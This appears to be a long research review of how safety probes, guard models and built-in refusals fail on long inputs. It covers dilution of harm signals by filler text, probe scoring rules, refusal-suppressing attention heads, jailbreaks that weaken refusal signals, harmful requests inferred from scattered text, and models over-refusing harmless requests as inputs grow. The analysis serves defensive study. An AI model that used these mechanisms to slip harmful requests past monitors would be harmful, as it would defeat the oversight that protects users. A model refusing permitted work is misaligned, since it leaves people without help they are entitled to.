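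A confound that is harder to dismiss is that some of the alarms may have come from the code in the attack prompts and not the harmful request. For the harmless prompts, the team had Gemini suggest repositories related to the user's question. If they did the same for the attacks, the filler around a request to break into a server may have included security tools. The error rates count whole prompts, so they don't show which token set off the alarm. A plot of token scores along a few of these prompts would show whether it was in the code or the request.

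The paper's explanation of its result is also inconsistent. Kramár and colleagues write that attention pooling "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts", which would mean false alarms. Their table shows the reverse, with no false alarms and 87.88% of attacks missed. Later in the passage, they say that MultiMax prevents dilution of the signal, which fits the table. They kept both the sentence about overtriggering and the numbers in a later version of the paper, so the numbers are the better guide.

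Small differences in miss rate between the better designs mean little, because the test may have included few long attacks. The paper lists 1,718 long attacks in its test set, but it also describes removing most of its long attacks because they overlapped with training prompts, which left 436. Every miss rate for a short-trained probe matches a whole number of misses out of 231. If the real sample was 231, the selected probe missed seven attacks and its MultiMax variant missed four.

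The team also asked complete language models to classify the same prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.06% of the long attacks. The smaller Flash Lite missed 55.41% of them, compared with 11.37% of the short ones. These models don't use a formula that averages token scores, so Flash Lite's failure needs another explanation. Dilution in the model's own attention is an obvious candidate.

### Training on long inputs instead

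The probe in the last row of the table uses the same attention pooling that missed 87.88% of long attacks, but the team also trained it on long inputs, and it missed 1.34%. A weighted average can therefore work at this length, and the earlier failure came from combining it with short training data. Given long examples, the probe can learn to give harmful tokens a large enough relevance advantage, or to score harmless code lower.

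Training on long data is expensive because the activations for inputs of up to a million tokens don't all fit in accelerator memory at once, so the software has to keep moving them in and out. The team estimated that this raises the cost of training 22-fold. Changing the formula gave similar results with short training data, and Kramár and colleagues conclude that better design can solve the long-input problem. That seems right for the prompts they tested, but the false-positive column shows that the result still needs to be checked on long harmless text. The thresholds were set on short prompts and worked very badly for several of the designs.

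An automated search also supports using maxima. The team started with an ordinary attention probe and used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best, to improve it. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at rules like MultiMax on its own. The final design uses both the highest and the lowest value of each feature across the input. It missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long harmless prompts. Long prompts partly guided the search, because the error it minimised included results on them, although no candidate was trained on them.

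### When an average works better

A maximum isn't always the better rule. McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules for detecting high-stakes conversations, such as those about medical or investment advice, where a model's answer could have serious consequences. On conversations unlike the training data, attention pooling, the plain mean and a softmax average that weights tokens by their own scores did best. The plain maximum and the maximum of rolling means came close only on one set of medical texts. The researchers think this is because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, while in the medical texts it may depend on specific words.

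Kramár and colleagues similarly found that attention pooling did slightly better than the rules based on maxima on 12 public datasets where the training and test examples came from the same source. So the failure on long inputs arises when the evidence sits in a few tokens and the test inputs contain far more other tokens than the training inputs did. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes the general trade-off: averaging weakens signals that are present in only a few tokens, while taking the maximum keeps them but is more sensitive to outliers.

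Taking the maximum also works only if the probe's score is meaningful at every token, which isn't true of every probe. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the probes learned to classify texts from the last token's activations only. Scoring every token with such a probe and keeping the maximum lowered its AUROC in all six cases tested, by up to 0.10. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. A team can't fix a last-token probe for long inputs just by changing the scoring rule.

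The order of operations also matters. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a study of detecting false statements by language models, found that taking the maximum before applying a small neural network did worse than taking the mean in nine of twelve settings. The maximum did better than the mean in all twelve when the network processed each token first. The Gemini probes also apply a small network to each token before MultiMax picks the highest scores.

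### How Constitutional Classifiers++ trains its probe

If the aggregation rule depends on the scores of individual stretches of text, training has to make those scores reliable. Cunningham and colleagues faced this problem because their probe scores a conversation while the model is still writing, and one confident score can trigger further action. But their training labels cover whole exchanges (a user's messages with the model's replies) and don't mark the token at which an exchange becomes harmful.

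Two exchanges can open with the same innocent questions about how payroll software stores passwords, and then one user asks for help breaking in while the other asks how to secure the system. If training applies the exchange's label to every token, the identical openings are labelled harmful once and harmless once, so the probe can do no better than give them a 0.5 probability of harm. But the opening is harmless in both cases. A probe trained this way would give intermediate scores to ordinary conversation, and the operator would have to raise the threshold to compensate.

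Cunningham and colleagues make two changes to the usual training. The first is smoothing. They average the probe's scores over the latest 16 tokens before computing the error, so that one odd token can't count as strong evidence:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

In the earlier example, a single misfire of +10 among scores of −1 produces a final score of −0.31, while a harmful passage of 50 tokens still reaches +10.

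The second change is the softmax-weighted loss. At each position the probe incurs a loss, which is large when the probe is confident and wrong. Instead of averaging these losses evenly, training weights them by

w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_k/τ)

where the sum runs over all positions k and the temperature τ is 1. Positions where the probe sees harm get nearly all the weight, and positions where it sees none get almost nothing.

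Suppose a harmful exchange has 100 scored positions, and the first 90 are innocent and score −5 while the last 10 score +5. An even average gives a loss of about 4.5, and training would push the opening's scores up. With the weights, the opening accounts for only 0.04% of the total and the loss is about 0.009, so the probe can keep scoring the opening low. In a harmless exchange where 99 positions score −5 and one scores +5, an even average gives a loss of about 0.06. The weighted loss is about 5, because almost all the weight falls on the false alarm. This asymmetry suits a system in which a single alarm can block everything that follows.

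The weights apply to the losses during training, not to the scores in use. The softmax average of McKenzie and colleagues instead merges token scores into one score for the whole conversation, so it can still dilute an early alarm. In use, Cunningham and colleagues' probe keeps a moving average because that requires storing one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores.

The paper doesn't discuss one effect of its loss on the payroll prompt. The loss treats harmless text after a harmful passage the same as harmless text before it, so it barely penalizes the probe for returning to a low score once the code begins. Good training should therefore produce a low score at the end, and a system that checked only the end would miss the attack. In their tests, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, so an early alarm still counted if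 the score later fell.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to break earlier safeguards, with a threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Adding either smoothing or weighting to the training let fewer attacks through, and adding both worked best, with about 1.4% of attacks succeeding. A window of around 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones. But the researchers cut all the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the results don't show whether the probe's false alarms stay rare at the lengths of the Gemini test.

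Training directly on the running maximum did worse than the weighted loss, even though it matches a system that acts on the maximum. This method corrects only the highest-scoring position at each training step, which can make learning difficult. A version that moved gradually from individual scores to the maximum also did worse than the weighted loss.

False alarms remain the weak point of this approach. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, found that such probes still react to technical terms in legitimate biology questions. It attributes this to rules that let a few high-scoring tokens decide the result. Its alternative trains the probe on the average of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows and penalises uneven scores within harmless exchanges. At a 1% false-positive rate,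 it caught 35.55% more harmful exchanges, in relative terms, than strong earlier probes.

This rule would keep the alarm in the worked example however much code follows, because the 50-token request contains 35 complete windows that each average +10. But the eight highest windows provide less corroboration than they seem to, because neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens. A single extreme token can raise 16 windows at once and fill all eight places. The exchanges averaged about 3,000 tokens, and a million-token prompt has hundreds of times as many chances to contain such a token. Probes with a maximum-based rule therefore most need testing on prompts of that length.

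## The view that models recognise harm but answer anyway

The Gemini probes that caught nearly all the long attacks used the protected model's own activations, so those activations probably contained evidence of harm. On the third view, the model could still answer because one computation detects harm, another produces the refusal, and the link between them fails. A better aggregation rule wouldn't repair that link, although a separate detector could still act on the evidence.

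### Directions and steering

To look for such a split, researchers extract directions from a model's activations. They run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the activations h at one layer and one token position, and subtract one average from the other:

v = mean of h over harmful requests − mean of h over harmless requests

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length one. A new request with activation (4, 7) scores 4 along this direction, close to the harmful average of 5. The second number doesn't affect the score because its average is the same for both sets. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which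 is 1 if the directions point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

A direction that separates the two sets may still play no part in the model's behaviour. Steering tests this by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + α·v

If adding the direction v makes the model refuse harmless requests, v can cause refusal. The opposite test, ablation, removes the component along v to see whether refusals stop.

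Steering a model into refusing, however, does not show which direction the model normally uses to refuse, or whether it took the request to be harmful. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted refusal directions for 11 kinds of request, from hate speech to questions with missing information. The directions typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless.

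### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Chat software adds a few fixed template tokens after each user message to mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that removing these tokens lowered the refusal rate on plainly harmful requests from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2. All three are open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

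The researchers then compared the activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last template token. The model usually refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so ordinary examples can't show whether activations reflect harm or refusal. Cases where the model mistakenly answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one help distinguish the two.

At each position, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of correctly refused harmful requests and those of correctly answered harmless requests. They then measured which average each mistake was closer to:

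s = cos(h, refused harmful average) − cos(h, answered harmless average)

A positive score means the request is closer to the harmful, refused group. At the instruction's last token, most harmful requests that the model answered fell in that group, and harmless requests that it refused fell in the other, so the grouping followed harm. At the last template token, the grouping instead followed whether the model answered or refused. The team also checked neighbouring positions, and only the instruction's last token sorted both kinds of mistake by harm in all three models.

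### The reply-inversion experiment

The clustering is only a correlation, and ordinary steering can't distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction. Adding the harmfulness direction (from the instruction's last token) made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction (from the last template token) raised this to as much as 100%. A model that represents a request as harmful will normally refuse it, so adding either direction should increase refusals.

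Zhao and colleagues designed a task to distinguish a direction that only makes the model refuse from one that makes it treat a request as harmful. After each request, they added a question asking whether it could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, the correct answer is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Adding a direction that only makes the model refuse should therefore leave the "No" in place, while adding one that makes the model treat the request as harmful should change the answer to "Certainly".

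With harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. This is the best evidence that the models compute harmfulness separately from refusal, because a single "refuse" signal can't produce both results.

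The comparison isn't perfectly even. The team applied the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the added question, but they applied the refusal direction to the whole input, including the template tokens, because it had almost no effect when applied only to those earlier tokens. They also worded the question differently for different models, because some ignored it and answered the original request.

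We can't infer how often the link between the two computations fails just from knowing that they are separate. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness score and tested it on harmful requests that the models had answered without any attack. It labelled 93.9% of them harmful in Llama 2, but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. By this measure, the two newer models also failed to recognise the harm in over 40% of these cases.

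Some of those misses may come from the detector, which compares each request with averages from only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. On a public moderation dataset, the Qwen2 version caught 21.5% of sexual content. Adding a small number of examples from that category raised the figure to 94.1%. Harmfulness directions also vary more between kinds of harm than refusal directions do, so a low score on a general harmfulness direction doesn't prove that the model failed to recognise a particular harm.

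### The refusal cliff

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can track a signal over a long stretch of text. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to distinguish harmful requests that a model refused from ordinary requests that it answered. The probe used the last layer's activations at the final token and was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples. The team then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning, and called its output the refusal score.

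In models that did badly on safety tests, the score rose during the reasoning and levelled off at about the same value as in safer models. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, which are a fixed template that closes the reasoning. The paper calls this drop the refusal cliff. Models that did well on the tests showed little or no drop, and in some of them the score rose at the end.

To find the cause, the team fed each attention head's output at the cliff to the probe separately. A few heads, mostly in the deeper layers, strongly lowered the probe's score. When the team switched off about 3% of the heads, chosen for this effect, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer) fell below 10%. Before any intervention, two of the models had rates between 19% and 38% on the same two benchmarks.

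So these models could refuse many more requests without learning anything new, and the refusal-suppression heads helped prevent them from doing so. But both benchmarks in the ablation test contain harmful requests, so the result doesn't show how many harmless requests the altered models would refuse. Switching off heads that favour compliance could make a model refuse more requests of every kind. Yin and colleagues also warn that the same heads may serve other tasks and that models can partly compensate for missing components.

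A smaller experiment is more directly relevant to long inputs. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, the cliff shrank and the model refused more often. Refusal was therefore weaker when more text separated the request from the answer. But that text was the model's own reasoning about the request, and a codebase might have a different effect.

### What the probe measures before the end

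The researchers trained the probe only at the final token, so its "refusal score" may not measure the same thing at earlier tokens. The refused examples were all harmful requests and the answered ones were all ordinary conversation, so the probe could separate them by subject as well as by refusal. A high score in the middle of the reasoning might mean that the model is on course to refuse, or only that the text is about something dangerous. The last-token probes in the previous section also did worse when researchers used them on every token.

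The drop itself is harder to dismiss as an artefact. If the closing template only distorted the probe's readings, the score should also fall in the safer models, and it doesn't. Yin and colleagues also report that the template produces a sharp drop after harmful requests but not after harmless ones. The meaning of the high scores before the drop remains uncertain.

If those scores reflect harm rather than an intention to refuse, the third view could still hold in a slightly different form. In this version, the model detects harm throughout its reasoning but never turns it into a refusal, so the heads have no decision to refuse that they could suppress. This would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal appears only at template tokens. A probe trained on both kinds of mistake, at several positions, could help separate the two accounts.

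### Harm signals during successful attacks

Three studies from 2026 looked inside models for signs that they had recognised harm when they failed to refuse. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) started with about 10,000 attack prompts and kept only the cases where the model refused the original request but answered the attack version. This left 378 pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3. They measured how strongly each attention head's output pushed towards refusal on harmless requests, on harmful requests the model refused, and on successful attacks.

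About 20 heads in each model, mostly in the first few layers, pushed towards refusal on plain harmful requests but much less under attack. Slightly fewer heads, mostly in the middle layers, pushed even harder under attack. Suppressing eight of the early heads made Llama 3 answer 95.0% of the requests it normally refuses and Llama 2 answer 81.6%. When about 20 randomly chosen heads were suppressed instead, the models answered only 4.0% and 10.2%, respectively. An attack can therefore succeed by disabling a small part of the network, though real attacks may also work in other ways.

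The evidence that harm signals persist is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In Llama 2, average activity along the refusal direction in the middle layers fell by 44%, from 0.397 for refused harmful requests to 0.222 for successful attacks. In Llama 3 it fell by 28%. The measure also averages absolute values, so a head that pushes against refusal raises the average as much as one that pushes towards it.

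When Yin, Han and Li divided each head's response among the input tokens, they found that the persistent activity in the middle-layer heads came mainly from the wording the attack had added, and hardly at all from the original request. These heads may detect signs of an attack more than the harm in the request. A long prompt with a harmful request followed by ordinary code contains no such wording, so it might not activate them. It might not suppress the early heads either, since the added wording also caused that suppression.

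Their detector supports this view more broadly. It selects parts of the network that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests, and flags an input if those parts are active enough. The team scored it with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and weights harmful and harmless cases equally. Across ten benchmarks, the detector scored 0.860 with Qwen-7B's activations, while using the model's refusals to classify the same inputs scored 0.506. The activations contained information about harm that the model's refusals didn't reflect.

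In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) used separate harmfulness and refusal directions to compare three kinds of attack. They measured both signals at the end of the prompt and over the first 32 tokens of the answer. The table summarises their results for a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Attack condition | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
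|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Reworded request | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Request disguised as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

Only persona framing fits the simple version of the third view, in which the model registers harm in the prompt but doesn't refuse. With reworded requests, the model answered even though the refusal signal was present, so that signal alone doesn't determine whether the model refuses. The signals during the answer are easier to explain, because by then the model is processing harmful text it has just written. The figures may also overstate the recovery, since the team measured each kind of attack at the answer token where its signal peaked.

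Chua and colleagues then trained models to activate the two directions together. Average attack success fell from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen2.5. The smallest improvement was on requests disguised as code, where Llama's rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. This makes sense if the method can connect a harm signal to refusal only when the model already produces that signal.

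But the training also included ordinary examples of refusals, which account for much of the gain. Training Llama on the same data without the coupling reduced average attack success to 15.7%. On reworded requests, attacks succeeded slightly less often against this model than against HARC (4.7% against 6.0%). Coupling more clearly reduced unnecessary refusals. On a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the coupled Llama refused 3.5%, while the model with ordinary refusal training refused 23.9%. This difference would be expected if coupling made refusals depend more closely on recognised harm.

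### Weak recognition or a broken link

The third study, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026), changed only the language of the request. It studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages that often refuses a request in English but answers it in another language. In the middle layers, the harmfulness directions for English and the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was almost at right angles to the harmfulness direction at every layer.

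When the researchers added the harmfulness direction once, in a middle layer, the effect faded within about two layers and never reached the output. When they added it at every step of the answer, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same size led it to refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. In this model, then, refusal depended on a harm signal that continued while the model wrote.

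Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the language gap is not a failure to detect harm. However, they measured a difference between harmful and harmless requests that was 50% to 70% larger in English than in the Indian languages, so the models may register the same kind of harm less strongly in those languages. If so, adding more of the harmfulness direction would work by making up for weak recognition, without repairing any link between recognition and refusal.

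A second intervention is better evidence of a problem after recognition. Attention in the last layer made refusal less likely, and halving its output restored refusals in 54% of the harmful cases without adding any information about harm. The change caused a refusal in one of 35 harmless cases and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Together, the two results suggest that recognition can be too weak and that later layers can counteract it, so the first and third explanations may both apply to the same failure.

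### Whether attacks lower perceived harmfulness

Other researchers think successful attacks work by making the request look less harmful to the model. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) found that effective attacks noticeably reduce a model's perception of harmfulness. In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues tested seven kinds of attack on five models. They found that the attacks strengthened components that favour compliance, weakened components that favour refusal, and moved the activations towards those of safe requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports that attacks on Llama 2 reduced the combined influence of the eight attention heads that mattered most for safety.

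Part of the disagreement is about which token position to measure. Zhao and colleagues note that earlier studies, including an earlier version of Ball and colleagues' paper, used the last template token. If activations there mainly reflect whether the model will refuse, a successful attack will look like a safe request simply because the model is about to answer both, and the same activations could support either account.

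The dispute remains even when researchers measure the harmfulness signal at the instruction's last token. Chua and colleagues did so and found that two of their three kinds of attack suppressed the signal. Zhao and colleagues found the same for some persuasive rewordings. Their detector caught between 41.6% and 75.0% of successful persuasion attacks, depending on the model, but at least 91.0% of successful attacks that added a meaningless suffix to the request.

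Whether a model still recognises harm when it gives a harmful answer probably depends on what the attack does to the request. Rewording or disguising the request changes the text the model has to recognise, so it often recognises the harm less well. Adding text around a readable request can prevent a refusal even when the model still largely recognises the harm. This pattern has exceptions. The same detector caught every successful attack that put the request inside a template in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but only 53.5% of such attacks in Qwen2.

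### From short prompts to long ones

The payroll prompt, like some of the attacks, leaves the request readable, so the third explanation is plausible for it. But most of these experiments used short requests, and most of the models were small, though Chua and colleagues repeated parts of their work on models with about 70 billion parameters. Yin, Han and Li included prompts with many examples before the request, but pooled these with other attacks and didn't report how their results changed with length. Applying the findings to inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens is therefore an inference.

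A long prompt also changes where the harm signal is measured. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the last token of the instruction comes right after the harmful request. In the payroll prompt, the last token before the template is part of the code. The code can't erase a harm signal on the request's own tokens, but the model begins its reply from the end of the prompt. If the signal is still strong there and the model answers, the link between the signal and refusal has failed. If the signal has faded by that point in the prompt, attention dilution is the simpler explanation.

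A long prompt might weaken refusal more than recognition, because a model can recognise the harm in a request from the few words around it, while refusal forms at the template tokens and has to draw on evidence from far back in the prompt. A long stretch of code could therefore stop the model from refusing a request it recognises as harmful, even without any wording designed to suppress refusal. In that case dilution would cause the failure, and the first and third explanations would describe the same failure at different points in the network.

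## Tests that separate the three explanations

Attention dilution, a scoring rule that discards the alarm, and a broken link between recognition and refusal can all produce the same harmful answer. An evaluator can tell them apart only by looking inside the system, or by changing one part of it and seeing whether the result changes. The table shows what each explanation predicts when a model that reads left to right receives a long input with a harmful passage at the start.

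| Measurement or repair | Dilution | Scoring rule discards the alarm | Recognition without action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early token scores | High, with or without the filler | High, with or without the filler | High, with or without the filler |
| Late activations, where a guard gives its label or the model starts its reply | Little sign of harm | No prediction, because the loss happens outside the model | Clear sign of harm, little sign of refusal |
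| Restoring the evidence share by removing filler | The guard flags the input, or the model refuses | The verdict becomes unsafe if the old rule was an average | Little change |
| Replacing the aggregation rule on stored activations | No effect on a guard's label or the model's refusal | The verdict becomes unsafe | A probe may flag the input, but the model alone would still answer |
| Strengthening the refusal signal | Refusals rise for harmful and harmless long inputs alike | The detector's verdict stays the same | Refusals rise mainly for harmful inputs |

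All three explanations predict the same early token scores, because text after the passage can't change the passage's activations. High early scores therefore can't distinguish between the explanations, though they rule out a simpler failure in which the detector never recognised the passage. The late activations separate dilution from recognition without action.

Replacing the aggregation rule is the easiest repair to test in isolation. An evaluator can store one set of activations and apply two formulas to the same token scores, so that nothing else changes. The Gemini comparison between the mean and the highest moving average comes close to such a test, although the two probes may have had different weights.

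Removing filler is harder to interpret because it also raises the score under mean pooling, which can correct the verdict even when attention didn't contribute to the error. When Chen and colleagues hid the filler from their guard models, the recovery was evidence of a cause inside the network, because those guards have no token scores to average.

The remedy of checking a long input in pieces changes two things at once. Each piece of 64 to 512 words has a higher evidence share than the whole input, but the method also labels the whole input unsafe if any piece is unsafe, which works like taking a maximum. Without the remedy, the six guards' average F1 score for unsafe inputs fell from 82.7 at 256 words to 40.2 at 32,768. With piece sizes adapted to the length, it fell only from 85.0 to 79.4. The false-positive rate rose from 16.9% to 29.4%. These results show that the remedy recovers many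 missed cases but increases false positives. They don't show which of the two changes is responsible for the recovery.

### Moving the passage from start to end

Moving a harmful passage from the start of an input to the end changes neither the input's length nor the evidence share. If the share alone decided the outcome, position would make no difference. Position shouldn't affect mean pooling either, as long as the passage's token scores stay the same, because an average ignores order. A moving average that the system reads only at the last token would respond much more strongly to a passage at the end. The protected model might also be more likely to refuse a request at the end, since the request would sit right beside the template tokens where refusal forms.

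Moving the passage by putting filler before it also changes the passage's activations, so an evaluator needs the token scores from both positions. If the scores hold steady while the verdict changes, some later step depends on the passage's position. If the scores fall, the filler has made the passage itself harder to recognise.

Chen and colleagues report only the verdicts, but the passage's position had a large effect on them. For user prompts of 256 words, unsafe recall was 6.7 points higher with the passage at the start or end than at the three positions in between. At 16,384 words, the gap was 30.9 points. For model answers, the gap grew from 0.1 to 17.9 points over the same range. Recall for answers was highest at every length with the passage at the start, and much lower with it at the end.

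Neither the evidence share nor distance explains this pattern. The share is the same at every position, and if distance from the final label were the main problem, the start would be the worst place for a passage. Chen and colleagues suggest that guards check both ends of a user's message for instructions and the beginning of an answer for safety cues. Attention dilution could still be part of the cause if the middle already gets less attention. But the advantage of the end isn't stable, since unsafe recall there dropped from 55.5% to 31.3% in prompts of 32,768 words.

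The averages also combine guards that performed very differently. At 8,192 and 16,384 words, recall for three guards differed by 38 to 44 points between the ends and the middle. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and PolyGuard performed well throughout, while WildGuard and ShieldGemma caught almost nothing at any position. Recall averaged over all five positions will usually be too low an estimate for a request at the start of a prompt, like the one in the payroll example.

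*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) reports a different pattern. The researchers mixed toxic, offensive or hateful sentences with harmless ones, numbered them, and asked three small general-purpose models to list the harmful ones. The main tests used prompts of 600 to 6,000 tokens. The models generally found harmful sentences most reliably at the beginning, though in longer prompts they sometimes did equally well in the middle. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports that position effects also vary by model when a harmless task comes with harmful material.

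Ghorbanpour and Fraser's results suggest that surrounding text may also lower recall by making a model more selective about what it labels harmful. When Llama 3 judged sentences from the hate-speech dataset one at a time, it labelled 71% harmful, but only 38% were. In long lists, it labelled a proportion closer to 38% but missed more of the harmful sentences. A more selective model would have lower recall even if it read every sentence equally well, so an evaluator who tracks only missed harm could mistake this effect for dilution.

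### Agents that refuse more, or less, as the input grows

Tests of whole systems are closer to what users experience, but they reveal less about the cause. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. They took harmful tasks and harmless counterparts from AgentHarm, a benchmark with simulated tools, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task description. They used the easiest version of each task, with detailed instructions, so that failures would mostly reflect the padding.

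In the main test, the task came first and random tokens followed. On harmful tasks, the refusal rate of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, rose from about 5% to nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens. The refusal rate of Grok 4 Fast, from xAI, started at about 80% and fell. The size of that drop is unclear, because the paper's abstract gives a final rate of about 10%, while its results section describes a halving, which would be about 40%. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout.

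All three explanations are about harmful requests getting through, so none predicts GPT-4.1-nano's rise in refusals. Grok 4 Fast refused less often, but that didn't mean it did more harm. Its scores on harmful and harmless tasks both dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and its score on harmless tasks reached zero at 200,000. In these tests the harmful passage is also the agent's instructions, so padding that hides the harm can also hide the task. Dilution could therefore account for both the drop in Grok 4 Fast's refusals and the drop in its scores.

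GPT-4.1-nano also got worse at harmless tasks. Its score fell from 80% to 40% at 200,000 tokens and was lower still at 800,000, where it refused less often than at 200,000. An evaluator looking only at its refusal rate might conclude that it had become safer and then less safe, when its performance on harmless tasks had declined throughout.

The type and position of the padding also mattered, although the paper reports these effects mainly as scores on harmful tasks. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest with fiction, followed by text related to the task's subject, random tokens, and then descriptions of other tasks. A formula based only on the evidence share would give the same result for all four types. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast lost ability faster when the padding came after the task, where it separates the instructions from the work.

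Hadeliya and colleagues report that a small proportion of refusals came only after the agent had used at least one tool, and that this proportion grew in long contexts, especially for Grok 4 Fast. These agents may have detected the harm late, from their own actions, and a late refusal can't undo what the agent has already done. The experiment can't establish the cause, because the researchers had no access to the activations and some refusals may have come from the model providers' filters.

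### Harm that the model has to infer

In the payroll example, one passage states the whole request. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested cases where the model has to work out the harmful aim from scattered information. For each of 100 harmful requests, they wrote one version that states the request outright and three that require inference. They tested each version without filler and inside book text of 16,000 and 64,000 tokens, which made 1,200 cases in total. A separate model graded the answers, which counted as unsafe only if they completely fulfilled the harmful request.

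The table shows the average percentage of safe responses from 15 models.

| How the request appears | No filler | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 99.9 | 95.9 | 94.5 |
| Inferred | 55.6 | 43.2 | 41.9 |

Most of the loss comes from the need to infer, which accounts for 44 points without any filler. Adding filler accounts for about 14 more. The effect of length varies by model. On the hardest type of inference, Qwen3-Next-80B's rate of safe responses rose from 29% without filler to 64% at 64,000 tokens.

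The results for requests stated outright are more relevant to the payroll example. Most models still handled them safely in the middle of 64,000 tokens of unrelated text, so filler of that length doesn't generally defeat a model's own safeguards. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, and its rate of safe responses fell from 100% to 55%. Some responses may have been safe only because the model failed to find the request. When harmless requests were stated outright, the open model GPT-oss-20b correctly identified 95% of them without filler but only 75% at 64,000 tokens.

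GPT-oss-20b worked out at least 95% of harmless aims from scattered information at every prompt length, so inference itself wasn't the obstacle. On the harmful versions, its safe responses fell from 89% without filler to 48% at 64,000 tokens. This drop is consistent with recognition without action, but the model could also have worked out what the user wanted without recognising that it was harmful.

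Fu and colleagues examined GPT-oss-20b's written reasoning at a context length of 16,000 tokens. At low reasoning effort, the model put the information together but didn't identify the aim as harmful in 72.7% of cases. In another 20.3%, it gave a warning and complied anyway. Only the second group clearly fits the explanation that the model recognises harm but doesn't act on it. At high effort, the two figures fell to 13.0% and 10.0%, so more reasoning mainly helped the model recognise the harm. These percentages are rough because written reasoning is an imperfect record of what a model computes.

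A better aggregation rule would help with only some of these cases. No single piece of text states the whole request, but in 53.7% of the inferred versions at least one piece contained some sign of harm, so an early alarm was sometimes possible. In the others, the evidence appears only when the model combines the pieces. A left-to-right model can't combine them until it reaches the last piece it needs, so keeping the highest early score wouldn't help.

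The study also tested stronger refusal training, using SafePATH, a safety-training method for reasoning models. In a model with 7 billion parameters, SafePATH raised the share of safe responses to inferred harm from 34.2% to 82.3%, but it also raised refusals on a separate set of harmless requests from 1.6% to 41.2%. Much of the improvement could therefore come from a greater tendency to refuse anything, so a test of this repair needs harmless inputs of the same length and form as the harmful ones.

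### Refusals that have nothing to do with harm

Refusals can also rise with length when nobody has asked for anything harmful. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) tested five models on a made-up reference work about fictional places, guilds and creatures. The text ranged from about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Some questions asked the model to confirm a false premise, such as the wrong size for a star. The correct response was to reject it.

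Claude Haiku declined to answer 0% of these questions at 2,000 tokens, 70.4% at 64,000 and 89.6% at 128,000, the longest input in its test. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose less steadily, from 15.4% to 78.8% at 512,000 tokens. Gemini Flash's rate reached 35.0% at 256,000 tokens, then fell to 25.0% at 512,000. The models rarely accepted the false premise. The highest rate for any combination of model, length and text format was 8.3%.

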